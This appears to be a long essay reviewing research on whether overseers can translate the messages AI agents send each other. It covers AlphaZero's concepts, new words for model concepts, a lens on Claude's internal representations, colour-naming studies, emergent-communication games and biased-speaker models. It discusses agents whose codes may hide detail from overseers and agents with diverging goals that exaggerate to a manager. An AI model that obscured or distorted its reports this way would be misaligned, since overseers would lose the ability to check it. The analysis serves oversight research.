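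Language models' representations apparently recover the boundaries of human categories but discard finer distinctions that people make, according to the summary of Shani and colleagues' finding in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Shani and colleagues caution that their measures are a proxy and don't capture every aspect of human abstraction.

If the finding holds for what the models write to each other, their messages would be easy to read but less precise than a person's. An overseer who needs the lost detail would have a problem, but wouldn't have to decipher an alien code. A system can also draw coarse distinctions in some areas and fine ones in others. A model that doesn't distinguish two kinds of bird may still separate two kinds of software fault that most people would lump together.

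Human categories vary from person to person. Xie and Alanwar describe a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. The speakers assumed that everyone else shared their version. People manage to talk despite this, so a machine's categories don't have to match ours exactly for its messages to be useful. The practical difficulty depends on how the categories differ.

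### Three ways to see more than people do

If a machine draws distinctions on the eight-step gauge that people don't, those distinctions could be finer, group the familiar steps in an unfamiliar way, or depend on something people can't sense.

Finer distinctions along a scale people already use are the easiest to translate. Suppose a machine divides each step in two and has a word for each half. A person who hears only "step 3" has even odds of picking the right half, but "the lower half of step 3" identifies it. If people can't see the half-steps, they can use a ruler and say "3.2". The descriptions also grow slowly, because each doubling of the number of levels takes only one more yes-or-no answer. Distinguishing 1,024 levels instead of eight would take seven more.

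An unfamiliar grouping is harder to translate. There are 255 ways to pick out some of the eight steps, and only 36 of them form an unbroken run that a person can describe by its first and last steps. The others have to be listed, which is manageable with eight steps. But a real machine might group thousands of situations that have nothing obvious in common except that the same response works in all of them. A list would then be too long to be useful, and an overseer would want to learn the grouping from examples and name it.

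Capability probably matters most where a machine combines information in a way people never have, even if they have all the same information.

Rewording can't recover a feature that people can't sense. Suppose the machine can tell whether a magnet behind the gauge is on, but people can't. The magnet is on half the time, so the machine's word for "on" carries one bit. If the magnet's state is unrelated to the steps, a translation into words about the steps loses the whole bit. If the magnet is on 90% of the time in the upper half of the scale and 10% of the time in the lower half, someone who can see the gauge can infer about 0.53 bits. People need an instrument, such as a compass, to get the rest.

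Huh and colleagues similarly expect two networks with different inputs to align only as far as the inputs carry the same information. In a preliminary test, language models' representations of captions were closer to vision networks' representations of the pictures they described when the captions were longer and more detailed.

People are sometimes in this position with each other. According to Xie and Alanwar, people born blind can learn a great deal about the appearance of animals from language, and they agree with sighted people about most of it. The two groups differ on colour, the aspect of appearance that language teaches least well. So words convey some of what a missing sense would have supplied, mainly the part connected to things the listener already knows.

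A machine's advantage in detecting differences that people miss comes from its sensors and records, not from how capable it is. A simple system with an infrared camera has this advantage, but a highly capable one that reads only the same documents as its overseers does not.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

Chess is a useful test of unfamiliar groupings because humans and machines can both see the whole board, so neither has information the other can't sense. Human players have also spent centuries developing concepts for the game, which makes it easier to tell whether a machine has found a new one.

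AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that the program's internal representations developed many strong correspondences with human chess concepts during training, having started with none. This is good evidence for convergence with people in a game where the rules are fixed and both sides want to win.

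Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for what was left over. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space, and searched for such directions without using human labels. The method works as follows:

1. At a given position, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible moves and replies and settles on the best line of play. The researchers also took lines from the same tree that the program judged clearly worse.
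2. They looked for a direction that was at least as active at every move of the good line as at the corresponding move of the worse ones. For concepts that consist of avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the condition.
3. They tested whether the concept was teachable by showing example positions to another AI agent that didn't know it. They kept directions that helped the agent to improve.
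4. They kept only concepts that carried information found in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones.
5. They found positions whose best play used each remaining concept, and gave these to human players as puzzles.

In symbols, the second step solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

where v is the direction, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal activity at move t of the good line and of a worse line. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. Keeping it small favours a direction that uses few of the network's units, which suits the idea of a concept as something with no irrelevant parts.

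To decide where in the network to search for new concepts, the researchers compared 17,184 positions and counted how many independent directions the network's activity used for its own games and for games between grandmasters. In two of the later layers, the activity used more directions for the program's own games, even though the positions themselves were less varied by the same count. New concepts seemed most likely in those layers.

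In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and takes pressure off Black's king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept behind this plan as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them.

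Four top grandmasters took part, each of whom had won a world championship title in some form of chess. They tried puzzles, saw AlphaZero's moves for positions that used the same concepts, and then tried again. Schut and colleagues report that the players were better afterwards at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. The players' comments also suggested that they understood the plans. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) concluded that the knowledge was "not beyond human grasp".

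The study tested only four players and compared each one's later performance with their own earlier performance. Some of the improvement could come from getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play, without grasping a particular concept. The teachability filter also removed any concept that another AI agent couldn't learn from examples. The study therefore shows that some machine concepts can be taught to the best human players, but not what share of AlphaZero's knowledge can be. The search also covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction, so it would miss any that the network stores in a more complex way.

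The researchers taught the players by demonstration to avoid having to put the concepts into words. These are therefore concepts that people can learn without being able to describe them very well. They could still be useful to an overseer, since someone who has learned to recognise the queen manoeuvre could label it and use the label in a report. But they have to learn the concept before they can label it, and in this case that took world-class players. Few people could do the same for an AI system in an unfamiliar field, where there may be no experts who are almost as good as the machine.

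Schut and colleagues think the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual human principles. Human players learn which ideas belong with which positions, and AlphaZero has formed its own associations. One would expect this of an unfamiliar grouping.

### New words for machine concepts

If machines group things in ways that people don't, perhaps we should name the groups. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that understanding AI is a problem of communication between two parties with different concepts. They call for new words, both for human concepts that we want to convey to machines and for machine concepts that we need to learn. One of their examples is the chess study, which Kim also worked on.

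Hewitt and colleagues make a practical case for coining new words. A word like "house" saves us from repeating a description and combines with other words to make "houseboat" and "courthouse". A good new word is general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to be informative. It also reminds people that they may not know what it means. OpenAI researchers once found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a special label for the machine's version of sentiment, since it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out.

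They tried this with Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a word to the model's vocabulary and trained only the vector of numbers that represents it. Each training prompt contained the new word and came with two responses, one marked as preferred. The model learned to interpret the word as whatever distinguished the preferred responses from the others. A user can put the word in an ordinary sentence, and the model behaves as before when the word is absent.

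Two of the experiments taught the model a human concept:

- **Length.** When the prompt asked Gemma for a response of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, it never complied in the tests. With a trained word in place of "ensure", many more responses had the right length.
- **Variety.** The model had to guess a hidden number between 1 and 9. Guessing at random finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance on average. A trained word for "diverse" raised its chances substantially.

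The remaining experiment went in the other direction, the one that matters for reading a machine's messages. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them out of 5. The researchers trained a word on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so that the word stood for the model's own standard for a good response. When asked for a response that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma produced effusive text with rich language. When asked for the opposite, it refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, claiming that it might be unsafe. Its lowest-scoring responses were often refusals. Scores averaged 3.8 for the first kind of request and 3.2 for the second.

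The word captured something about the model's preferences and gave the researchers a way to refer to them, but they still had to read the responses to work out what it meant. In effect they learned the word from examples, as the grandmasters did. They didn't test whether people who had studied such examples could predict what the model would call good, so the experiment shows that a machine concept can be named, but not that people come to understand it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They think a new word will succeed only if the concept is just beyond what people already know.

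They also answer several objections, including that the gap will close by itself because models keep getting better at human tasks. They reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were approaching human ability, but that a machine that can do what we can't is likely to have concepts we lack. This is plausible, and AlphaZero is an example. Most of the evidence for convergence comes from systems that were still catching up with people, and neither side has shown what happens to the gap as systems begin to surpass them.

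Another objection is that existing words are enough, since a longer phrase can always describe a new concept. Hewitt and colleagues mostly concede that such a description may exist for any concept, but argue that a long one gets in the way of communication. So the disagreement is largely about how inconvenient long descriptions are. If "zop", which takes nine words to describe in English, came up in every message, the new word would soon be worth learning, but for a concept that appeared twice a year the phrase would do.

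Hewitt and colleagues disagree with those who would instead map every circuit in a network, or who think the most exact explanation is the best. They argue that such a map wouldn't scale to large models and that even a complete one might not help. Biologists have mapped every neural connection in a small worm, but the map alone didn't let them understand the worm. Hewitt and colleagues also argue that more detail doesn't always make an explanation better, because nobody would try to explain a network by listing its atoms.

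A new word helps little, however, when people can't sense the feature it names. If we agreed to call the state of the hidden magnet "vim", we would know when the machine was talking about it. But without a compass, we couldn't check whether the machine was right or learn the word by looking at examples.

### Which internal distinctions a model can put into words

Language models are a special case because they already produce human words, so one can ask how much of what goes on inside them is in a form they could express. Gurnee and colleagues investigated this in several versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026).

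As a language model processes text, each layer of computation passes a vector of numbers to the next. The researchers worked out, for each word or part of a word (a *token*) in the model's vocabulary, the direction of change in this vector that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They did this by measuring how small changes to the vector affected the model's later output, and averaged over 1,000 texts so that the result didn't depend on any one context. They call the tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of effects. Applied to the vector at some point in a text, it gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce.

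The list often contains concepts that the model never writes down. When the model is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at the intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this changed the answer as intended 54% of the time for the smallest model and 70% for the two larger ones.

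The words on the list make up a small part of the model's activity. About 25 of them are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the vector. For a typical concept, 6–7% of the variation in its representation lies along directions tied to words.

The experiments don't support the conclusion that more than nine-tenths of what a model represents is beyond words. In one, the researchers showed the model a passage with lines of a fixed width. It continued with line breaks in roughly the right places, so it was keeping track of the width, yet no numbers appeared on the list. When they asked for the width, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. The same information was there in both cases, but it took on a form tied to words only when the task required it. Much of the activity outside the words also seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, which are distinctions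 a person could describe with some effort if they had a reason to.

The small part of the model's representation that is tied to words accounts for a disproportionate share of the computation one would want to read. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then tried to change its choice. They split the representation of another item into the part tied to words and the remainder, and substituted one part at a time. The part tied to words put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Suppressing the directions tied to words also badly impaired multi-step reasoning and summarization, but hardly affected simple classification and multiple-choice questions.

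This is fairly good news for anyone who wants to read what such a model is reasoning about. Gurnee and colleagues suggest it happens because a language model acts only by producing words, so a format close to words is also convenient for its internal results. They predict that models able to generate images might develop a visual part to their reasoning. By the same logic, a system that acts by moving chess pieces or motors would gain little from organising its thinking around human words, and AlphaZero's concepts were indeed hard to name.

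But the lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the reader has to put them together. A concept with no name in any language would show up as several loosely related words, or might not show up at all. The lens is therefore better at finding distinctions we already draw than ones we don't, so we can't use it to count how many distinctions a model draws that we don't.

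The researchers found some lists they couldn't make sense of. They don't know whether these come from noise in the method, from concepts that lack a one-word name, or from meaningful content they failed to recognise. They also haven't measured how common the unreadable lists are. The lens also doesn't show how the words on a list are related, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to guess the relation.

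## What if the agents' task needs different distinctions from everyday life?

An agent could see the world as people do and still have different things to talk about. In the colour games, researchers either made every chip equally likely to come up or took the frequencies from human naming. A working agent's needs come from its job, and they can differ from ours in how often each meaning comes up or in which differences between meanings affect the outcome. A change in frequency shifts the boundaries between words, while a change in which differences matter can produce words with no everyday counterpart.

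### What people need to say about colour

Much of the evidence on how far needs shape human vocabularies again comes from colour. In *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the World Color Survey and collected new data from the Tsimane', who farm, hunt and forage in lowland Bolivia, from Spanish speakers in a neighbouring town, and from English-speaking students near Boston. Everyone in the new study named 80 colour chips. Some participants could use any word they liked, while others had to choose from the most common terms, and the results were similar.

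To measure how precisely a language communicates a colour, the researchers imagined a listener who hears the word and has to find the chip. The listener's *surprisal* for a chip c is

S(c) = Σ p(w|c) log₂ ( 1 / p(c|w) )

where the sum runs over all the words w that people use for the chip. A lower figure means that the words narrow down the colour better. A listener who heard nothing would have a surprisal of log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits. The average across the chips was 4.88 bits for Tsimane', 3.86 for Bolivian Spanish and 3.80 for English.

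In all 110 languages of the survey, people communicated reds and yellows more precisely than blues and greens. The two regions are similar in size on the chart, but most languages divide the warm region into more words, according to MIT's account of the study. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to what people talk about. In a large collection of photographs in which people had marked the salient objects, they found that the objects tended to have warm colours and the backgrounds cool ones.

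Gibson and colleagues found that colour is more useful in some cultures than in others. The Tsimane' agreed with one another less than the other groups did about the colours of familiar objects, and were less likely to mention colour when describing them, though they used colour words more for artificially coloured things. Gibson and colleagues suggest that industry makes colour words more useful by producing objects that differ only in colour. Chaabouni and colleagues cited this finding in support of varying the distance between the target and distractor colours, with small distances representing societies that need to tell similar shades apart.

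The warm–cool pattern could come from human eyesight alone, not from what people need to communicate. To test this, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, used a clustering algorithm to divide the 80 chips into as many groups as each language had colour terms, using only distances in CIELAB. These artificial vocabularies also communicated warm colours more precisely than cool ones.

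They then looked for signs of need in another way. They treated each vocabulary as a communication channel and worked out which need distribution would let it convey the most information. For that distribution, a simple relation holds:

−log p(c) = S(c) + a constant

The more often a colour comes up, the more precisely the vocabulary communicates it. Zaslavsky and colleagues checked whether real languages fit this relation under two candidate need distributions. The one based on how often each colour appeared in an object rather than the background of the photographs fitted well, with a correlation of 0.83 and a slope close to 1. The one derived from the artificial vocabularies, which reflect only eyesight, had a correlation of 0.32. They concluded that both perception and need shape colour naming.

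The photographs matter because they are independent of language. Researchers who infer needs from a vocabulary have to assume that the vocabulary suits those needs, so they can't then use the good fit as evidence that it does.

*What we talk about when we talk about colors* (Twomey, Roberts and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by inferring needs from one kind of data and testing them on another. The researchers started from the colour chips that speakers of 130 languages had chosen as the best example of each colour word. If every shade of green came up equally often, the best green should lie at the middle of the category. If speakers choose a yellower green, the yellower shades presumably come up more often. The researchers used the need distribution that assumed the least among all those consistent with the chosen examples.

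Averaged over the languages, people needed to mention some colours, such as bright yellows and reds, up to 36 times as often as others, such as browns and blue-green pastels. The colours people needed to mention most matched those of salient objects, including the ripe fruits that primates eat. Needs also varied between languages, partly with location and the local plants and animals. The inferred needs predicted how languages divide up the colours better than assuming that people need to mention every colour equally often, even though Twomey and colleagues had not used those divisions to infer the needs.

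Human needs are very uneven and differ from place to place, yet people can still translate between their languages. If an agent's needs differed from ours only in this way, its language would probably be no harder to translate than a foreign language about the same subjects.

But these studies concern vocabularies that already exist. To show that agents with different needs develop different codes, researchers would have to train agents under those needs. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* instead trained its networks with every relative equally likely to come up, and applied the human frequencies only when grading the codes.

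### The same scale with different needs

The eight-step gauge, with "low" for steps 1–4 and "high" for steps 5–8, illustrates both kinds of difference. Suppose a speaker reports the step using one of two words, and the listener guesses a number. The penalty for a wrong guess is the square of the error, so the listener does best by guessing the average of the steps the word covers. If all the steps are equally common, the best boundary is between 4 and 5, and the average penalty is 1.25.

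Suppose that each of steps 5–8 comes up nine times as often as each of steps 1–4. With the old boundary, the cost is still 1.25. The best boundary is now between 5 and 6, which reduces the cost to 1.01. This boundary falls among the common steps, so the vocabulary distinguishes them more finely. Even if steps 1–4 almost never came up, the boundary would move only one step further.

The words are still recognisable as "low" and "high", but translating them that way would be a mistake because the boundary has moved past step 5, which a person would call high. When the agent uses its word for "low", the step is 5 in 69% of cases. Translating that word as "5 or below" fixes the problem. An observer would notice the shift quickly because step 5 appears so often in the record.

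A difference in what the listener has to decide has a larger effect. Suppose all the steps are equally common again, but the listener only has to decide whether the gauge shows 8, perhaps because a boiler bursts at 8 and is safe at every other step. The best two-word code now has one word for step 8 and one for everything else. The table compares this code with the everyday words.

| Code | Bits about the scale | Average squared error | Correct answers to "Is it 8?" |
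|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 5.25 | 87.5% |
| 1–4 / 5–8 | 1 | 1.25 | 87.5% |
| 1–7 / 8 | 0.54 | 3.50 | 100% |
| 1–4 / 5–7 / 8 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 100% |

The code for the boiler is perfect for its task, although it conveys only about half as much about the scale as the everyday words do. The everyday words are no more help than silence, because even a listener who hears "high" should answer "no", which is right three times out of four. (If missing an 8 cost more than three times as much as a false alarm, the everyday words would help a little, since the listener could sound the alarm at every "high".)

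The boiler code differs more from our vocabulary than the code with the shifted boundary does, but it is easier to translate because "eight" and "not eight" are short, accurate translations. The only limitation is that we can't learn anything else about the gauge from the translation.

### Utility against informativeness

The boiler code gains *utility* but loses *informativeness*. Tucker and colleagues illustrated this conflict with the passenger who has two words for steering a car. In the useful code, the words mean "straight" and "veering", while the most informative codes divide the circle of angles in half.

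If every angle is equally likely and a tenth of the circle counts as straight, the useful code carries 0.47 bits about the angle. If only a hundredth counts, it carries 0.08 bits but still works perfectly for keeping straight. A code that divides the circle in half always carries 1 bit. It also transfers better to other tasks, since a driver who knows which half the wheel is in might use the same two words to turn left or right.

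The two demands conflict only when the speaker has too few words. Tucker and colleagues point out that, without a limit on complexity, a speaker could satisfy both by conveying everything it knows. On the gauge, a third word is enough. The last code in the table uses 1.41 bits, is perfect for the boiler, and describes the scale better than "low" and "high" do. An agent with plenty of capacity may therefore have no reason to give up a general description, but if its reward depends only on the boiler, it has no reason to provide one either.

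Their training objective rewards utility and penalises reconstruction error and complexity. Suppose utility is the share of correct answers about the boiler and reconstruction error is the squared error on the gauge. The boiler code's utility is 0.125 higher than the everyday code's, but its error is 2.25 higher. With two words and no penalty on complexity, the boiler code wins if the weight on utility is more than 18 times the weight on error. The exact ratio depends on the units, but a developer who gives error no weight will always get the boiler code.

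A complexity penalty makes this worse, because the boiler code uses 0.46 fewer bits than the everyday one. The same kind of penalty helped to produce human-like codes in the colour games, but there even a simple code had to cover the whole range of colours. When the task depends on a single distinction, the penalty favours a code that drops all the others.

Tucker and colleagues expect human-like communication to lie somewhere between the extremes, where all three terms have some weight. The gNID scores of their colour agents fit this expectation, since the agents were much further from human naming when the researchers rewarded utility alone. But it is unclear where a reward for informativeness would come from outside the laboratory. Agents can see whether a task succeeded, but as Tucker and colleagues note, people can't directly observe whether a listener has formed the right belief, so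 it isn't obvious how a speaker would estimate informativeness.

A code built around a task can be easy to translate into instructions. Suppose a lever has to go down when the gauge shows 1, 4 or 6, and up otherwise. The best code has one word for 1, 4 and 6, which is awkward to describe as a range of gauge readings but easy to translate as "lever down". Andreas and colleagues called this translation by use, in contrast to translation by belief. The translation stays short even when the situations the word covers have nothing obvious in common, but it doesn't help us judge whether the lever should have gone down.

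### Success without shared meaning

In the examples so far, someone who knew the task could guess what the code would be about. Early experiments with photographs gave a reason to doubt that this always holds. According to the summary in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024), Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni surprisingly found in *How agents see things* (2018) that the codes agents developed in discrimination games also worked extremely well on random noise.

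Noise images contain no dogs or boats, so if a code still lets the listener pick the right one, its messages must be able to convey something other than the objects people would name, perhaps patterns of light and dark. Success in the game is therefore poor evidence of which concepts the messages convey, although people had expected agents that succeeded with photographs to be communicating about what the photographs showed. The messages may still carry information about objects, since patterns of light and dark also differ between dogs and boats.

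Ben Zion and colleagues found a mathematical reason why this can happen. They call a code *semantically consistent* if two inputs that get the same message are, on average, more alike than two inputs picked at random. In symbols,

E[ ‖x₁ − x₂‖² given that S(x₁) = S(x₂) ] < E[ ‖x₁ − x₂‖² ]

where x₁ and x₂ are random inputs, S(x) is the message the speaker sends for x, and ‖x₁ − x₂‖ is the distance between the inputs. This is equivalent to requiring that the variance among inputs sharing a message be smaller, on average, than the variance among all inputs.

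In the reconstruction game that they analysed, the cost is the squared distance between the listener's guess and the input. The argument that this game produces consistent codes is short:

1. The listener's best guess for a message is the average of all the inputs that get it.
2. The average cost is then exactly the variance among inputs that share a message.
3. The best code is therefore the one that makes this variance as small as possible. If any consistent code is available, the best code must be consistent too.

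The theorem assumes that the listener can learn any rule for interpreting messages. It also makes the game equivalent to a standard clustering problem, which groups similar things together.

In the basic discrimination game, the program draws the distractors at random, independently of the target. The listener can rule out any distractor that would have got a different message, and has to guess among the rest. With one distractor, the best code is the one that minimises

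Σ P(m)²

where P(m) is the share of inputs that get message m and the sum runs over all messages. The formula depends only on how often the speaker uses each message. Which inputs share a message makes no difference, so a code that assigns inputs to messages arbitrarily can be optimal as long as it uses all the messages equally often. If there are twice as many inputs as messages, for example, the speaker can pair each input with one that is quite unlike it and still play as well as possible. Ben Zion and colleagues proved that the same holds for any number of distractors.

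On the gauge, there are 35 ways to divide eight steps into two groups of four, and all of them let the listener win 75% of rounds against a random distractor. One division is "low" and "high". Another uses "zop" for steps 3–6 and a second word for steps 1, 2, 7 and 8. In a reconstruction game the "zop" code is useless, because the steps for each word average 4.5, which is what the listener would guess without hearing anything.

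The "zop" code also fails the test of semantic consistency, since sharing a word doesn't make two steps any closer on average. Yet "upper half of low or lower half of high" translates "zop" perfectly, so a code can fail this test and still be translatable. An inconsistent code might have a simple description that distance doesn't capture, and a consistent one might need a long list of exceptions. But inconsistent codes can be arbitrary in many more ways, and when there are many varied inputs, an arbitrary grouping will usually have no short description.

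Ben Zion and colleagues tested the theory on two sets of images. In one, each image showed a single object with a random shape, colour and position. The other contained handwritten digits. Speaker could send four symbols from a set of ten, and the discrimination game had 40 distractors. The researchers measured the variance among images sharing a message and compared it with a baseline that shuffled the images among messages while keeping the number per message the same. They also tested how well every pair of agents could pick the target from 41 images. For agents trained on reconstruction, the choice was the image closest to Listener's reconstruction.

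| Images | Training game | Correct choices among 41 images | Variance within a message, compared with shuffled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 32% | 48% lower |
| Shapes | Discrimination | 62% | 18% lower |
| Digits | Reconstruction | 88% | 64% lower |
| Digits | Discrimination | 79% | 31% lower |
| Digits | Discrimination with distractors showing other digits | 87% | 24% lower |

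For shapes, the agents trained on discrimination were twice as good at picking the target, but their messages grouped the images less sensibly. For digits, the agents trained on reconstruction sent messages that identified the digit almost perfectly, although nobody had told them that digits mattered. In the ordinary discrimination game, images with the same message were much less likely to show the same digit.

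The discrimination codes were still more consistent than the shuffled ones. The theorem shows only that arbitrary codes can be optimal, and real networks tend to treat similar inputs similarly even when the reward doesn't require it. In theory, the best discrimination code also uses as many messages as possible, but on digits the agents trained on discrimination used about 400 different messages, compared with about 2,500 for those trained on reconstruction.

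The choice of distractors also matters. In their 2021 colour games, Chaabouni and colleagues required a minimum distance between the two colours, which probably helped to produce compact, human-like categories. Two similar chips never appear together under this rule, so the players lose nothing by giving them the same word. On the gauge, if the distractor has to be at least four steps away, "low" and "high" never fail, but with the "zop" code the listener sometimes has to guess.

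The choice of distractors can affect whether agents' messages reveal everyday categories. Ben Zion and colleagues show that when the distractors always come from a different category than the target, each of the best messages is used for only one category. When the distractors always come from the same category, a good speaker uses different messages for things in that category, and the messages reveal little about the category itself. This supports Levy and colleagues' suspicion that agents choosing between photographs of giraffes talked about something other than giraffes. Many jobs resemble this second game. For example, a warehouse agent that handles only boxes never needs a word for "box".

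Reconstruction is only a partial remedy because its guarantee depends on how distance is measured. Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge that the distance between raw images may not reflect how much they differ in meaning. If an agent reconstructed according to its own measure, its messages would be consistent by that measure but might look arbitrary to us. The colour games avoided this problem because they used CIELAB, which is based on human colour perception.

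### Do many tasks lead to a general code?

These worries mostly concern agents with one narrow job. Advanced AI is more likely to do many jobs, so one might expect it to need a code that works for all of them, which seems much like an informative code.

The gauge example gives this reply some support. Suppose the listener will be asked one of seven questions, from "Is it above 1?" to "Is it above 7?", all equally likely, and the speaker doesn't know which. With "low" and "high", the listener is right 86% of the time on average, and no other two-word code does better. The listener is right 79% of the time with the boiler code and 71% with no message. The number of wrong answers across all seven questions equals the distance between the true step and the listener's best single guess, so choosing a code for all seven amounts to playing a reconstruction game.

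But this works because the questions treat neighbouring steps alike. Suppose the listener could face any possible yes-or-no question about the steps, including "Is it odd?" and "Is it 3, 4, 5 or 6?". Taken together, these questions make no two steps more alike than any other two, so all 35 equal divisions do equally well. Having many tasks leads to human-like categories only if the tasks as a whole group things roughly as people do. This is plausible for agents that work for people, since people choose the tasks, but less so for the internal stages of a technical process.

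It also matters whether the speaker knows the question. If both agents know that today's question is whether the gauge shows 8, they can use their two words to answer it, then use the same words tomorrow to report whether the gauge is above 2. They would then answer every question correctly, while a single code for all questions would be right only 86% of the time. Agents that always know which job they are doing therefore have an incentive to reuse a small vocabulary with different meanings in each job, as people do with "positive", which is good news in conversation but often bad news in a lab result. A translator would need evidence from each job.

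Experimental evidence for the reply is indirect. In Tucker and colleagues' experiments with photographs, agents handled unfamiliar objects better when the researchers rewarded informativeness. Ben Zion and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Guo and colleagues, in which a code's transfer to new tasks depended on both how much information its messages carried and how similar the inputs sharing a message were. Ben Zion and colleagues take this to suggest that codes from reconstruction games should serve other tasks better. Huh and colleagues also expect a system's representations to become more constrained as it learns more tasks, though their argument concerns representations inside a network, not the messages it sends.

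These findings suggest that general codes help with many tasks, but they don't show that agents rewarded for many tasks will develop them. Tucker and colleagues trained each team on a single task and left the relationship between multi-task utility and informativeness for future work.

### Professional jargon as a parallel

People are the best example we have of broad agents, and they don't use one vocabulary for every purpose. Even for colour, they have specialised vocabularies. *Semantic Context Matters* (2026) lists the naming conventions of artists, manufacturers and product catalogues, and the standard named colours for web pages. It also cites earlier work arguing that many applications need more than the eleven basic colour terms of English.

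Jargon is encouraging in one respect, because an outsider can learn what a paint manufacturer's colour name refers to by looking at the paint. *Semantic Context Matters* keeps a fixed model of how people perceive colour and lets each specialised name belong, to varying degrees, to one or more ordinary categories. The names differ between trades, but they all refer to the same colours. Similarly, a translator could express the agents' task code in everyday terms if the code referred to things people can observe.

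The parallel is weaker in how jargon arises. A chemist learns technical terms through ordinary language and can define them for a student in the same way. Apprentices have to learn a trade's terms and customers sometimes have to understand them, which limits how private the vocabulary can become. Agents that invent a code from nothing have no shared language in which to explain it, and they may never have to teach it, which is what kept vocabularies simple in the experiments of Carlsson and colleagues.

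Even a well-understood jargon conveys only what the task requires. If an overseer worries that the boiler might be too cold, at step 1 or 2, a perfect translation of the agent's message as "not eight" doesn't help. The agent may know the exact step, but its task gives it no reason to mention it.

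## Does competition push agents towards codes people cannot read?

In the examples so far, the speaker and the listener wanted the same outcome. An agent that reports "not eight" when the boiler is too cold isn't hiding anything, because its job never required it to mention the cold. Under competition, a speaker and a listener may want different outcomes, which affects how much the speaker is willing to reveal. The companies that build agents also compete on speed and cost, which may affect whether the agents use words at all.

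Conflict between agents mostly makes their messages vaguer, and people can still translate a vague message. Commercial rivalry threatens translation more, because it gives developers a reason to replace words with a faster channel.

### A speaker with a different goal

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard account of biased speakers in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose an agent reports how urgent a repair is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and a manager decides how much of a budget to spend on it. The manager wants the spending to match the urgency. The agent wants the manager to spend 0.1 more than that. Each one's penalty is the square of the gap between the actual spending and the spending they wanted.

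Exact reports can't work here. If the manager believed them, the agent would report 0.6 whenever the true urgency was 0.5. The manager would learn to subtract 0.1, the agent would exaggerate further, and the numbers would stop meaning anything.

A vaguer code can survive. Suppose the agent has only the words "low" and "high", and the manager interprets each one correctly:

1. If the boundary is at 0.5, the manager spends 0.25 on hearing "low" and 0.75 on hearing "high", the averages of the two ranges.
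2. An agent that sees an urgency of 0.45 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25. It therefore says "high", and the boundary at 0.5 doesn't hold.
3. If the boundary is at 0.3, the manager spends 0.15 or 0.65. An agent that sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference.
4. Below 0.3 the agent prefers the result of saying "low", and above 0.3 it prefers the result of saying "high". Neither player has a reason to change.

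With a bias of b, the boundary between two words falls at ½ − 2b. At a bias of 0.25 it reaches zero, so the agent would say "high" every time and the manager would learn nothing from the word. More generally, a code with N messages is possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The table applies this condition to four levels of bias.

| Speaker's bias | Most messages possible | Where the boundaries fall | Bits conveyed |
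|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 2.55 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0 |

Conflict makes the code coarser, especially at the end of the scale towards which the speaker exaggerates. But each message still covers an unbroken range, so it has a short translation, such as "0.3 or above". A reader needs to know where the boundary is, because this agent says "high" about some repairs that most people would call fairly minor. Knowing the boundary was also enough when unequal needs shifted it.

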